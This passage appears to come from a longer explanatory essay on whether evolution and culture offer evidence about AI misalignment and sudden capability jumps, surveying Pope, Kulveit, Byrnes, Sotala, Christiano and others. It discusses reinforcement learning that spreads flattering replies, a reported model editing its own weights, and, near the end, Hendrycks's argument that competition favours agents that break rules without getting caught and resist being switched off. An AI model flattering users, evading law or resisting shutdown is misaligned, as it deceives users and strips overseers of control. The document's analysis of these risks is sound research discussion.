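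Cannell replies that selection also operates on larger units. A population ruined by a selfish gene loses out to others, limited migration slows the gene's spread, and organisms have defences against genes that copy themselves at the body's expense. All of this happens, but most of it is selection between populations, which is usually weak for genes because of migration. Cannell also points out that companies mostly pursue profit even though much of their innovation comes from internal competition. But owners check a company's profits every few months and close or sell it if it keeps losing money, while species face a comparable test much less often.

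Relative frequency also can't show that humans as a species have succeeded, because the shares of a gene's rival versions add up to 100 per cent whether the species has eight billion members or eight thousand. The size of the human population is a success in the ordinary sense, but it didn't guide the selection of human brains.

### Selection for existence

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, uses "natural selection" in a more radical sense, for the general tendency of the things around us to be things that are good at existing. It favours genes that promote survival, but also ideas that stay in the mind, tools that are easy to copy and even rocks that have come to rest at the bottom of a mountain. By that standard humans may be doing remarkably well, because we have a fair chance of spreading to other stars and lasting a very long time. She finds this surprising, since our ancestors' urges developed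 in very different conditions and few species could do such a thing. She also thinks we could easily destroy ourselves first.

The writer Gwern replied to her that natural selection rewards relative success, not existence, and that the Price equation contains no term for total existence. In the town of bakers, before any learners lapsed, selection raised the share of sour bakers from 50 to 60 per cent. If everyone had half as many learners, the town would shrink from 100 bakers to 50, and 30 of them would bake sour bread. The share would still rise by 10 points, because the covariance and *W*, the average number of learners by which we divide it, would both be half as large.

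Cultural selection can also spread a practice among the learners in a community that is dying out, so even people who count it as part of the process can't assume that it favours lasting communities.

Grace could reply that she is talking about persistence, which is broader than selection in biology. A rock at the bottom of a hill, for example, has persisted without producing more rocks like itself. But persistence is then a poor test of whether a process passed on its aims, because survival is useful for almost any purpose. A person who wants to compose operas has to stay alive, and so does one who wants to conquer a continent. One reply to Grace makes this point about settling the galaxy, and adds that we could be much more hopeful about AI if we only wanted it to pursue what any capable system would pursue anyway.

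Cannell's second argument resembles Grace's. He thinks biological evolution is "being usurped by memetic/info evolution", so the successful patterns of the future will increasingly be something other than physical genes. He hopes people will move beyond biology, which he says would take them outside genetic evolution but still leave them within evolution. TekhneMakre sees this hope as an example of the problem, because genetic selection produced a creature that looks forward to the end of that selection.

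A critic commenting on Cannell's essay calls his use of the general process a "retcon", a rewriting of an earlier story to fit later events. If we say that a search was always for whatever it happened to produce, no result could count as a mismatch. The charge is only partly fair to Cannell's first argument, because he names a result that would have proved him wrong, human extinction. It is much more damaging to his second argument. If patterns of any kind count, an AI that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with copies of itself would be an evolutionary success. Another commenter makes a similar point, that evolutionary pressure may favour our replacement by fitter AI, which presumably we don't want.

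### One history, many objectives

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes says he thinks arguing over evolution's true objective is a mistake. He treats evolution as a learning algorithm that rewards some genes more than others, and asks what it rewarded. The reward could have been for copies of genes in DNA molecules, in DNA or an accurate computer simulation, or in anything that does the job of DNA. These descriptions fit the history of life equally well, because until now genes of the relevant kind have existed only in DNA.

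The descriptions would give different results in some possible futures. If people moved their genetic information into another molecule, or copied their minds and bodies into computers, they would score zero by the first measure but could score very well by the third. We can't determine from the past whether that would be success or failure. The same problem arises for the program trained on mazes with green exit doors, because its training never distinguished exits from green doors.

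This weakens the thought experiment about the DNA-free child. Parents who accept the treatment have abandoned genetic fitness if only DNA counts, but they may have preserved fitness by a broader measure if the new machinery carries the same information. The thought experiment still shows that the parents don't care about DNA itself, but it can't show how far they would fall short of the standard that shaped them.

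Sperm banks and contraception are much less ambiguous. A man who could have ten more children and chooses not to will usually leave fewer copies of his genes, whether we count DNA, simulations or some new molecule. Only the broadest descriptions, which count ideas as well as genes, could treat a childless teacher with many pupils as a success. So Byrnes's argument mostly affects claims about the distant future and has little effect on the evidence that people now pursue things other than spreading their genes.

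Byrnes would choose the description closest to how people will actually build powerful AI, but he thinks none is close enough to teach us much. He uses the human case only to argue against the extreme opinion that a system trained by reward can't possibly end up wanting something else.

### Fitness as a measuring stick

Both sides have assumed that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. Sotala thinks this is misleading, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target.

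In his example, a breeder wants pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, and a single gene has a light version, which makes up 60 per cent of the copies, and a dark version. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, 36 of the 48 with one copy of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. The light version rises to 67.5 per cent. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, each original light copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two versions, and they reflect how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. In either case, it would be odd to say the breeder was breeding for fitness.

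The trait that selection favours often changes. Industrial soot darkened parts of England, and dark peppered moths became common because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, pale moths took over again. Sotala concludes that we should expect animals to pursue the particular things selection favoured, and that humans still do. We want sex and children, and we want to protect children, including other people's.

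He also doubts that contraception was a sharp break. Parents limited their families long before it existed, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Perhaps selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things that people in rich countries still use. Sotala is optimistic about AI because developers can keep their training criterion constant, so an AI trained only to act on human values might hold on to them more reliably than people have held on to any one of their many competing desires.

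He is right about the word "fitness", and his point affects Cannell's argument as well as Yudkowsky's. If fitness was never a target, humans can't have hit it or missed it. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Evolution doesn't plan, so he no longer thought it made much sense to say that humans are misaligned with its goals. But he kept a more modest version of the warning, that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced a creature that tries to do another.

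Sotala's optimistic lesson is less convincing, because it depends on which trait we say selection favoured. People who enjoy sucralose are still pursuing sweetness, so by his account nothing has gone wrong. But selection favoured that taste only because it led to energy. The moth breeder wanted paleness itself, so getting pale moths was enough. An AI developer is often more like a doctor who wants a patient to be well nourished but can check only whether the patient eats sweet things. A constant criterion would help that developer only if it picked out the right thing, because otherwise a system could do exactly what its training rewarded and still fail to do what the developer wanted.

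### Do genes still control culture?

One well-known answer comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash" (quoted in *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity*). Genes can limit culture by shaping what people are able to learn and like. For example, primates communicate mainly by sight and sound, so no human society has a language of smells. Sperber argues that human minds also pull stories and practices towards certain forms.

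Selection on genes can also limit culture, because people with harmful customs leave fewer descendants, but this takes a long time. Suppose a habit reduces the number of children people have by a fifth, and everyone has it except the 1 per cent who carry a gene that makes them completely immune. The immune people have 25 per cent more children than everyone else. Even so, they need about 21 generations, or more than 500 years, to become half of the population. Real genes have much smaller effects on behaviour, so the response would be even slower.

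Culture also affects genetic evolution, because a custom that lasts for many generations can change which genes succeed. For example, in some peoples that have kept cattle for thousands of years, most adults can digest milk. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* quotes Henrich's opinion that culture has been the central force in human genetic evolution for hundreds of thousands of years, and criticises El Mouden and her co-authors for neglecting culture's effect on genes.

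If Henrich is right, the objection's second premise is too simple, because culture helped make the humans who supposedly escaped. This is probably the best biological support for the objection. But even then, culture worked by changing which genes left more copies. A taste for learning from skilled elders would have spread because learners had more surviving children, and it would have produced people who admire skill rather than people who calculate fitness.

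Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, go further than Henrich. They conclude that culture can adapt people to new conditions better than genes can and is probably driving human evolution, mainly through culturally organised groups. They think culture increasingly bypasses genetic evolution and weakens its capacity to adapt people. If so, humans are going through a change comparable to the one that turned single cells into animals, with inheritance shifting from genes to culture and the evolving unit shifting from the individual to the cultural group.

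For example, suppose short-sighted people used to have 10 per cent fewer surviving children than others because they hunted badly or fell more often. Genes for short sight would have become rarer. Once everyone can buy glasses, the difference disappears, so the covariance between those genes and the number of children falls to zero and genetic selection stops acting on them. University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes a newer theory by the two researchers in which culture "preempts" genetic adaptation in this way, with glasses and surgery as examples. In a commentary, Waring (2021) and his co-authors suggest that the process could reinforce itself, because weaker genetic adaptation leaves more adaptation to happen through culture.

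Other researchers are more cautious. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, describes the claim that culture bypasses genetic evolution as one researchers sometimes make, and acknowledges that others may disagree. The claim about groups is harder to establish. Animals evolved as units because their cells mostly stopped competing with one another, and because whole animals reproduced and died. Modern countries have a lot of internal competition and rarely die, and people move and copy freely between them. The faster spread of cultural solutions is much better supported, and it doesn't require groups to become anything like organisms.

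### What the objection does to the three claims

The objection refutes claim (c), that nothing selects what humanity does, but it barely weakens claim (a), that individual people don't aim at genetic fitness.

Cultural selection supports claim (b), that genetic selection no longer steers what humanity does, which is the opposite of what an optimist would want. It is a second, faster process that helps explain how genetic selection lost its influence, and Waring and Wood's theory, if it is right, describes that loss.

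The objection could still help the optimist if cultural selection usually pushed people back towards having many descendants. Cannell suggests that it would work against the wide use of contraception, but contraception has spread through much of the world. Several of Cannell's commenters expect genetic selection to correct low fertility eventually. Another replies that a training process that is still running is little comfort if its product is cleverer than the process, changes much faster and has different goals. A correction that takes 500 years or more leaves people plenty of time to alter or replace their genes.

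The optimist might instead point out that AI systems too will very likely always be under selection of some kind. But this predicts only that we will end up with AI systems that are good at persisting or at getting themselves copied. Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, shows how far this can be from what people want. Farmers who weed by hand pull up the plants they can tell apart from rice, and over centuries this selection has produced a form of the grass that closely resembles young rice plants and is harder to find.

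## Did culture speed humans up by storing knowledge or by starting a second search?

The warning about AI concerns abilities as well as goals. Soares predicts that an AI's skills will suddenly extend to new situations, and he cites human history as a precedent. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but it began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago, and people have since walked on the Moon. Human brains have changed far less than human abilities over the past 100,000 years, so most people in this dispute credit culture. They disagree about whether culture kept knowledge that used to die with its owners or started a new process that finds better ideas. If it only kept knowledge, AI developers have less reason to expect a similar jump, because training already keeps what a model learns.

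### Learning that outlives the learner

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, defends the storage explanation. He says that what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. It passes on only its genes, which differ only slightly from those of the previous generation. Humans, however, teach other people part of what they know before they die. A fisherman who has spent thirty years learning where eels gather can tell his daughter in an afternoon.

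Pope estimates the size of this effect by supposing that a brain makes two updates, or small changes in what it has learned, per second. Over a 20-year generation, which is about 630 million seconds, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, about 120,000 updates' worth survives. Genetic selection makes one update per generation, when some individuals leave more offspring than others, so on these assumptions culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

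The estimate assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of genetic selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because brains seem to have the better learning method. But a generation of selection acts on variants of thousands of genes across a whole population, while many brain updates may record only trivial facts. If a brain update were worth a thousandth as much as a generation of selection, culture would be about 120 times faster than genetic selection. Pope also counts only one person's learning, which makes his figure too low. The exact number is unreliable, but culture would be much faster than genetic selection under most reasonable assumptions.

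### Why Pope expects no such jump in AI

On this account, humans sped up because culture preserved learning that would otherwise have been lost. Brains did billions of times more learning than genetic selection did, but nearly all of it disappeared when people died. AI training doesn't lose learning this way, because developers put most of their computing into one large model, and every step of gradient descent adds to the same parameters.

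Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times more computing than the outer one, but later work got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner process. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubts that tuning GPT-4 used as much computing in total as the final training run.

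He concedes that developers train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses several times more computing than the one before, so the older models hold little worth saving. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used a ninth as much as the latest. Reusing their computing perfectly would add about 11 per cent, far less than a factor of 100,000.

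Pope says that to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, developers would have to build a learner inside their training process, give it a training measure unconnected with what they want, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process has, and then never intervene. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn almost nothing from its explosions.

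Pope does think AI abilities could grow very quickly in other ways. For example, AI systems might speed up AI research, or collect their own training data by running biology experiments. He thinks the second is riskier because a model gets its values mainly from its data, so a system that chose its own data could drift away from human values. But he expects smaller jumps than the one humans made, and time to experiment along the way.

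Pope's argument covers training but leaves out use. A model can pick up a new fact in a conversation, but it normally loses the fact when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the model still knows it. A person would remember it. By Pope's reasoning, a system that kept the useful parts of millions of conversations might gain a great deal. The gain could be modest, though, because nobody knows how much of that material is worth keeping.

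### Kulveit's objection

Kulveit replied to Pope's essay after it won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He thinks the essay's account of evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong, because animals already had many ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach by example, and beavers leave dams behind. Mothers also affect their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and they pass on useful microbes.

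In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. These "mirror neurons" seem suited to imitation, and Kulveit takes them as evidence of a channel that could carry a lot of information from parent to child. If the channel had existed for millions of years, it would be odd for such a large benefit to have gone unused.

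Some psychologists argue that mirror neurons come from ordinary learning by association, in which case they don't show that genetic selection built a channel for imitation. Kulveit's other examples don't depend on them.

In his answer to Kulveit, Pope says the channels through which animals pass knowledge to the next generation are full, so each generation gets a fixed head start. Suppose each generation learns 100 units of knowledge and passes on half of what it knows. The first generation passes on 50 units, the second passes on 75, and the amount approaches a limit of 100. These animals would therefore look no cleverer after a million years than after a few hundred. In humans the channel kept widening, so the head start kept growing.

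Kulveit doubts that animals already pass on as much as they can. He thinks a monkey could pass on far more by imitation, but that doing so has not been worthwhile. Neither of them measures how much a chimpanzee could pass on, so this part of the dispute is unresolved.

### Culture as a search

Kulveit argues that culture sped humans up by starting a second evolutionary search. Once ideas can spread by themselves, as infections do, many brains try out variations at the same time, and the search continues after any one person dies. He credits this search with finding fire, language and trade between specialists.

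To show how this differs from storage, he imagines a fantasy world in which reciting one particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises the speaker's genetic fitness by 50 per cent. The string is no longer than sixteen typed characters, so any ape that could repeat a short phrase could remember it and pass it on, but the apes gain nothing until one of them discovers it. After that, even if apes learn it only from their parents, the share who know it grows from 1 per cent to half in about 12 generations.

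If the example is taken literally, nobody would ever find the string. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ strings of that length, and 10,000 people trying a new one every second for 300,000 years would get through only about 10¹⁷. Real breakthroughs must be easier to find, perhaps because their early stages are already useful. A family can benefit from keeping a natural fire burning before anybody knows how to light one. Such breakthroughs make progress smoother, which weakens the string example as an argument for sudden jumps. But the example still shows that being able to store knowledge is different from having it.

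Language may be a more realistic case. Jacob Cannell, who argued that humans have done well by genetic fitness, thinks symbolic language was the decisive step, and Kulveit replies that this supports Kulveit's own view. The same telephone wire can carry much more information once there is a modem at each end. Similarly, ape brains may be able to use a code that no ape invented, since apes can learn some signs from people, though researchers dispute whether this amounts to language.

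Kulveit also warns against inferring the cause of the jump from the traits people have now. Genes have been adapting to culture for roughly ten thousand generations, so human children may have become unusually good at learning from others only after culture took off. Similarly, the fact that chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves doesn't show that their ancestors had an unused capacity for harmlessness.

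### Why a second search is not a learned optimiser

Kulveit finds it reasonable to compare genetic selection to a training process and the brain to the learned optimiser that process produces. He thinks culture relates to the brain very differently.

Genetic selection built the brain, which is a single system that pursues goals. A woman who wants fruit can picture an orchard, compare two routes to it and take the shorter one. Her goal is somewhere in her brain, and we can often learn what it is by asking her or by watching what she does when her route is blocked.

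Cultural selection is possible because brains can copy, but brains did not design it to reach a goal. It acts on cultural variants, such as recipes and rumours, which many people hold at once and which can outlast all of them. Its criterion is cultural fitness, which nobody chose and no planner in the process pursues. If Hofhuis and Boudry are right about the witch-hunts, nobody's plan explains why the belief in sabbats spread, even though Bishop Binsfeld had plans.

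A learned optimiser fails when it has the wrong goal, like the maze program that looks for green doors, but cultural selection can fail even when everyone involved has good goals. Suppose all the doctors in a country sincerely want to cure people, and each copies the treatments of whichever colleague has the most grateful patients. Most people recover from colds anyway, so a useless cold remedy earns plenty of gratitude and spreads, and examining the doctors' motives would not reveal the problem.

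Cultural selection can also speed up when people copy more often, even if no one learns or remembers more. The sour bakers with a 5 per cent advantage in learners needed about 95 rounds of copying to become half of the town's bakers. That takes more than 2,300 years at one round per generation, but about eight years at one round a month.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. People's goals do much to determine which ideas spread, since we mostly copy what we like, and cultural selection has helped produce companies and armies, which do plan. But we can't predict which ideas will spread among many people or machines just by checking that each one has good goals.

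### Is the human case evidence at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects Pope's conclusion that evolution provides no evidence. He imagines a history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, abilities rose gradually, and people consciously worked to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that seeing such a history would make us less worried about AI, so our actual history should make us at least somewhat more worried.

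The effect may be small. Suppose you start with even odds that AI abilities will jump. You also think the human jump had a 60 per cent chance of happening if such jumps are common among learning systems, and a 50 per cent chance if they are rare. Learning that it happened raises your estimate from 50 to about 55 per cent.

Pope would say that the estimate shouldn't move, because we know why human capabilities jumped and AI training lacks that cause. This reasoning is sound if both claims are true. If one guest falls ill after dinner, the others might worry about the food, but not once they learn that he ate nuts and is the only one allergic to them. Kulveit denies that we know the cause. If he is right, Pope's reasoning doesn't apply and Mowshowitz's argument does.

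Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's list of the mistakes developers would have to make is far too demanding. He argues that an inner learner could cause trouble whether or not anybody built it deliberately. It would need only enough optimisation power to outperform the outer process at the tasks that matter, not a billion times more, and the outer process could intervene and still fail to control it. He notes that genetic selection has never stopped acting on culture. It limited monasteries, for example, and kept culture more closely tied to reproduction when culture changed slowly.

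He thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble the human one. AI systems that improve AI research are like people working out how to teach other people, and systems that collect their own data are like people preparing lessons for children. If a system could do a human researcher's work at computer speed and run as many copies, he sees no reason why research couldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. But an experiment that takes a month in a laboratory would still take a month, and this would slow some fields more than others.

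Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about goals. Pope says that modern people learn afresh from birth, rather than being ancient people placed in new surroundings. He compares their different behavior to that of a newly trained system whose data are different. Mowshowitz is not reassured, because developers also train each new model on new data with new methods, so its goals would depend on details that nobody fully controls.

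### Would developers overlook what evolution overlooked?

In a 2018 blog post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason to expect smoother progress, according to *Changing selection pressures argument*. He argued that genetic selection was not favouring chimpanzees' ability to accumulate culture, because it can't favour a trait for helping distant descendants and it acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on what they know. Chimpanzees may therefore have been a few simple changes away from accumulating culture for a long time. AI developers, by contrast, would select for the ability to build on knowledge all along, because it makes systems useful, so they would see it improve steadily.

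Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds this argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He considers three possible main reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives each a probability that he describes as very rough: it is not useful to them (40 per cent), selection did not favour it (45 per cent), or it is too complex for them to acquire (15 per cent).

Only the second reason clearly supports Christiano, but there is some evidence for the first. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest that culture becomes exponentially more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of getting a skill right, the skill lasts for about 10 people on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95 per cent, it lasts for about 20. In the earlier calculation, passing on 95 per cent of knowledge instead of 90 per cent would raise the head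 start from 900 units to 1,900. So a species' knowledge could rise steeply even if its copying improved slowly.

Developers may also overlook something important. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book, *Perceptrons*. If an overlooked idea works better with more computing, finding it late produces a bigger jump, because more computing is available by then. Developers might also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure, hoping that other abilities follow, and so risk the mistake that Christiano attributes to evolution. One commenter on Ngo's essay replies that what developers test for matters more than how clever they are, so even clumsy developers would make steady progress if they kept checking whether their systems were useful.

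Christiano's argument works better against the storage explanation than against Kulveit's. Developers know they want models that remember, and they are working on it. But they usually test one system at a time, and such tests can't show which ideas would spread among many systems.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

In his January 2025 essay on the sharp left turn, Steven Byrnes thinks that Pope describes only part of what culture does. Open-ended progress needs a way to generate new ideas, select the better ones, and build on those that survive. Genetic evolution and science both have all three. Pope says a lot about generating ideas and passing them on, but Byrnes thinks he neglects selection and accumulation.

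Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics although nobody gave them new information. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved in a similar way because it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won. A proof-checking program can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. Human mathematicians worked without one for thousands of years because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and this judgment also works in subjects where no program can check the answers.

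He partly accepts a sceptic's complaint that people judge badly in subjects like moral philosophy and military strategy, where they rarely find out whether their answers are right. The witch-hunts are a worse example. Interrogators generated stories, readers took up the most alarming ones, and Binsfeld's handbook built on them. All three ingredients were arguably present, but the process accumulated errors.

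The selection Byrnes describes can happen inside one mind, as when somebody drops a bad idea, while Kulveit's search needs a population. So Byrnes's account allows a single AI system to take off. He expects a gradual change that might take a couple of years, and doesn't think it has to happen in one training run.

### Do AI systems of late 2026 have all three?

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that released AI models lacked the full combination to any significant degree. They could generate ideas and often judge them well, but they kept what they worked out in use only until the conversation ended. They learned permanently only during training, which people arranged.

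Generation and judgment have improved since then. In September 2026, CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reported that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction. A laboratory of people and models has all three ingredients. Byrnes would not count this as the model having them, because people still train the next model, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with nearly the same brains.

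Accumulation is still the weakest part. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report that researchers mostly treat lasting learning as managing context, the text a model can consult while it works. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an undated post, no frontier model could yet learn by changing its parameters during use, and learning from context probably only recombines abilities a model already has.

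Saved notes may be a way around this. *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are getting better at using memory files, which could become a quite useful form of lasting learning during 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. Byrnes can't easily dismiss notes, because one of his own examples of accumulation is scientists deleting mistakes from textbooks. But reading a textbook also changes a student's brain, whereas reading notes doesn't change a model's weights.

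Predictions about learning in the parameters themselves have varied widely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel didn't expect a solution within the next few years, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying one in 2026. Two research results from autumn 2026 partly solve the problem.

Google Research described a model that alternates between use and a kind of sleep. During sleep it moves what it has learned into new parameters, writes practice examples for itself, filters them and trains on those that pass. It learned a series of new languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* stresses that people set the architecture and the training rules, and that the method is research and not yet a product. The model has a version of all three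 ingredients, but learning languages and facts from supplied text falls well short of discovering something new.

In November, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights (*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, The Rio Times, 2026). The best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of eight sessions, the model tested its edits and then withdrew them, which is a simple form of selection. But every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The newspaper found no independent replication.

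Byrnes's claim therefore still seems right about released models if accumulation has to happen in their parameters, but it is much less secure if shared notes count as accumulation.

### What would separate the explanations

If Pope is right, AI progress should follow how much AI systems retain of what they learn, and large gains should need a lot of retained experience. Under Kulveit's explanation, one short idea or a better code could produce a large gain without more storage. Christiano's argument implies smooth progress in whatever developers measure, with surprises mainly in what they don't. Byrnes expects fairly little from systems that lack even one of his three ingredients, but he expects a system with all three to keep improving the longer it runs, without new data or a new design from people.

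Researchers could test several of these predictions at once by freezing a model and letting copies of it work on hard problems for months while keeping notes. Some groups would get more space for notes, while others would keep the same space but copy from whichever group had done best. The results would support Pope if the extra space mattered most, or Kulveit if comparison and copying did. Testing the copies on unfamiliar problems would show whether they had learned anything general. If they improved for a few weeks and then stopped, the notes would be giving them only a fixed head start, as Pope says animal traditions do.

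Human history is harder to use as evidence, because no one can rerun it. Farming began independently in about six places, which counts against the idea that it required one extremely lucky discovery. It also began some 6,000 years before writing, so it didn't depend on that way of storing knowledge. Foragers in each place may have gradually learned enough about plants to make farming possible, or a change in climate may have made it worthwhile. Neither explanation shows whether culture mainly stored what individuals had learned or selected among many competing practices.

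## What in AI development could play the part of cultural selection?

For most of human history, cultural selection ran alongside genetic selection. It was much faster, and nobody had chosen its criterion. If that history is any guide to AI, it matters whether AI development contains a second process of the same kind. The four obvious candidates are gradient descent, which adjusts a single network; developers' decisions about which models, data and methods to keep; customers' decisions about which products to use; and the training of later systems on text that AI systems write.

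### Testing the candidates

Of the four, gradient descent fits Lewontin's three conditions worst. It works on a single network with no competitors, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and all the change belongs in the transmission term. The procedure raised a parameter from 2 to 2.18 by calculating which direction would reduce the error, not by trying several values and keeping the most successful. An apprentice who improves a recipe by adding salt does something similar.

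Selection does appear in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more common. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's replies flatter the user, and people approve of 60 per cent of flattering replies and 40 per cent of frank ones. If each round of training adjusts each kind's share in proportion to its approval rate, flattering replies rise to 14 per cent after one round and outnumber frank ones after six. Real methods use more complicated formulas, but they push in the same direction.

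Developers' choices easily meet the conditions. A company trains many versions of a model, drops most of them, and reuses the data, code and sometimes the parameters of the rest in the next model. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's account of how it updates GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company takes a pre-trained model and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It had made five major updates in the year since the model's launch.

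Training methods also spread between companies, because researchers read one another's papers and change employers. A method that spreads this way is a cultural variant in the ordinary sense, and the researchers who adopt it are its learners.

Customers also select which products survive. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions, because products vary, new ones descend from earlier ones, and purchases determine which lines continue. Nobody sets the criterion, which is whatever makes people pay or come back. That can include charm and habit as well as quality.

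Recycled text is harder to classify. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 1 per cent of documents, and every model uses it twice as often as it appears in that model's training data. If a quarter of each new model's data comes from the previous model, the phrase levels off at 3 per cent of the models' output. If half does, the phrase gains another percentage point with each new model until something else limits it. This is biased transformation, but selection also occurs when people post some of a model's answers and forget the rest, or when developers' filters let some kinds of text through more easily than others.

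| Process | Does it meet the conditions? | What it favours | Pace | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on one network | Not for the network, but roughly for kinds of answer in reinforcement learning | Low error, high reward | Seconds to minutes per step | The developer |
| Developers choosing models, data and methods | Yes | Good test results, low cost | Weeks to months | Each developer, for its own models |
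| Customers choosing products | Yes, if later products copy the popular ones | Whatever people pay for and return to | Days to months | No single company; regulators in part |
| Outputs entering later training data | Only if people or filters keep some outputs more than others | Text that people publish and filters accept | One round per new model | Developers, for their own data only |

Customers' choices and recycled text are the closest to cultural selection, because they work largely by criteria that nobody chose.

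### Which process stands for evolution?

The usual comparison matches genetic selection with training and humans with the trained model, which leaves no obvious place for culture. Jacob Cannell instead compares genetic evolution to technological evolution, the long process in which engineers try designs, copy the good ones and abandon the rest. He compares AI training to the learning a brain does during its life. On this view, a trained model is like an adult, whose goals depend on upbringing as well as inborn design.

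The choice of mapping affects what counts as going wrong. Suppose the market favours whichever financial chatbot sells the most insurance, but one developer trains its chatbot to give honest advice, and it loses customers as a result. On the usual mapping nothing has gone wrong, because the chatbot does what its training rewarded. On Cannell's mapping the chatbot has departed from what the outer process, the market, favours, much as people who use condoms depart from what natural selection favours. Most of us would be glad that it had. A mismatch of this kind is bad only when the outer process favours something we want.

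Technological evolution is part of human culture, so on Cannell's mapping cultural selection already plays the part of genetic selection in AI development and needs no counterpart of its own.

Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, who wrote at the 2022 AI Safety Camp and say they are not AI safety experts, add culture to the usual comparison as a third objective. The base objective, which the outer process optimises for, is genetic reproduction. The "mesa-objective", the goal of the learned optimiser, covers survival and desires such as sex. The memetic objective is the spread of ideas, which can help or hinder the other two. For example, religious bans on contraception raise birth rates, and celibacy rules lower them among clergy.

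Farlow and colleagues think an AI system could absorb cultural traits from its data or develop its own, and that these might become obvious only after testing. They offer analogies but no experiments. The word "objective" is also misleading, because no system pursues the spread of ideas in the way that a learned optimiser pursues its goal. But their point about testing is good, because developers usually test one system at a time.

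Another proposal compares AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Developers choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour that earns a reward, much as dog breeders decide which animals mate. Natural selection had no purpose that humans could betray, whereas a breeder can see that the puppies bite and choose different parents. The results with dogs are fairly encouraging, since most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Gradient descent might work better than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter in a useful direction, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation to occur by chance. A language model can also represent what people want from it, which a dog's genes do not.

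Deliberate selection doesn't guarantee the intended result, however, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, which can happen when breeding reactivates a dormant gene. Similarly, a model that can describe honesty accurately isn't necessarily honest.

### Does competition select for selfish AI?

AI developers, like breeders, select for the traits they want, but they also compete with one another. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition will push AI systems towards selfishness whatever their developers intend.

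Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He argues that AI agents will differ, because users will adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate existing ones. Some agents will also be copied more than others. Selection will therefore act on AI agents, and among competing creatures it tends to favour those that spread their own information at others' expense. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish whether or not the animal intends anything by it.

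Competition between companies and between armies would play the part of cultural selection. Suppose one firm tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second firm's agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and other firms copy them. Agents that are awkward to switch off also outlast those that are easy to switch off. If agents with such traits left 10 per cent more copies than the others at every monthly update, they would go from 1 per cent of all agents to half in about four years.

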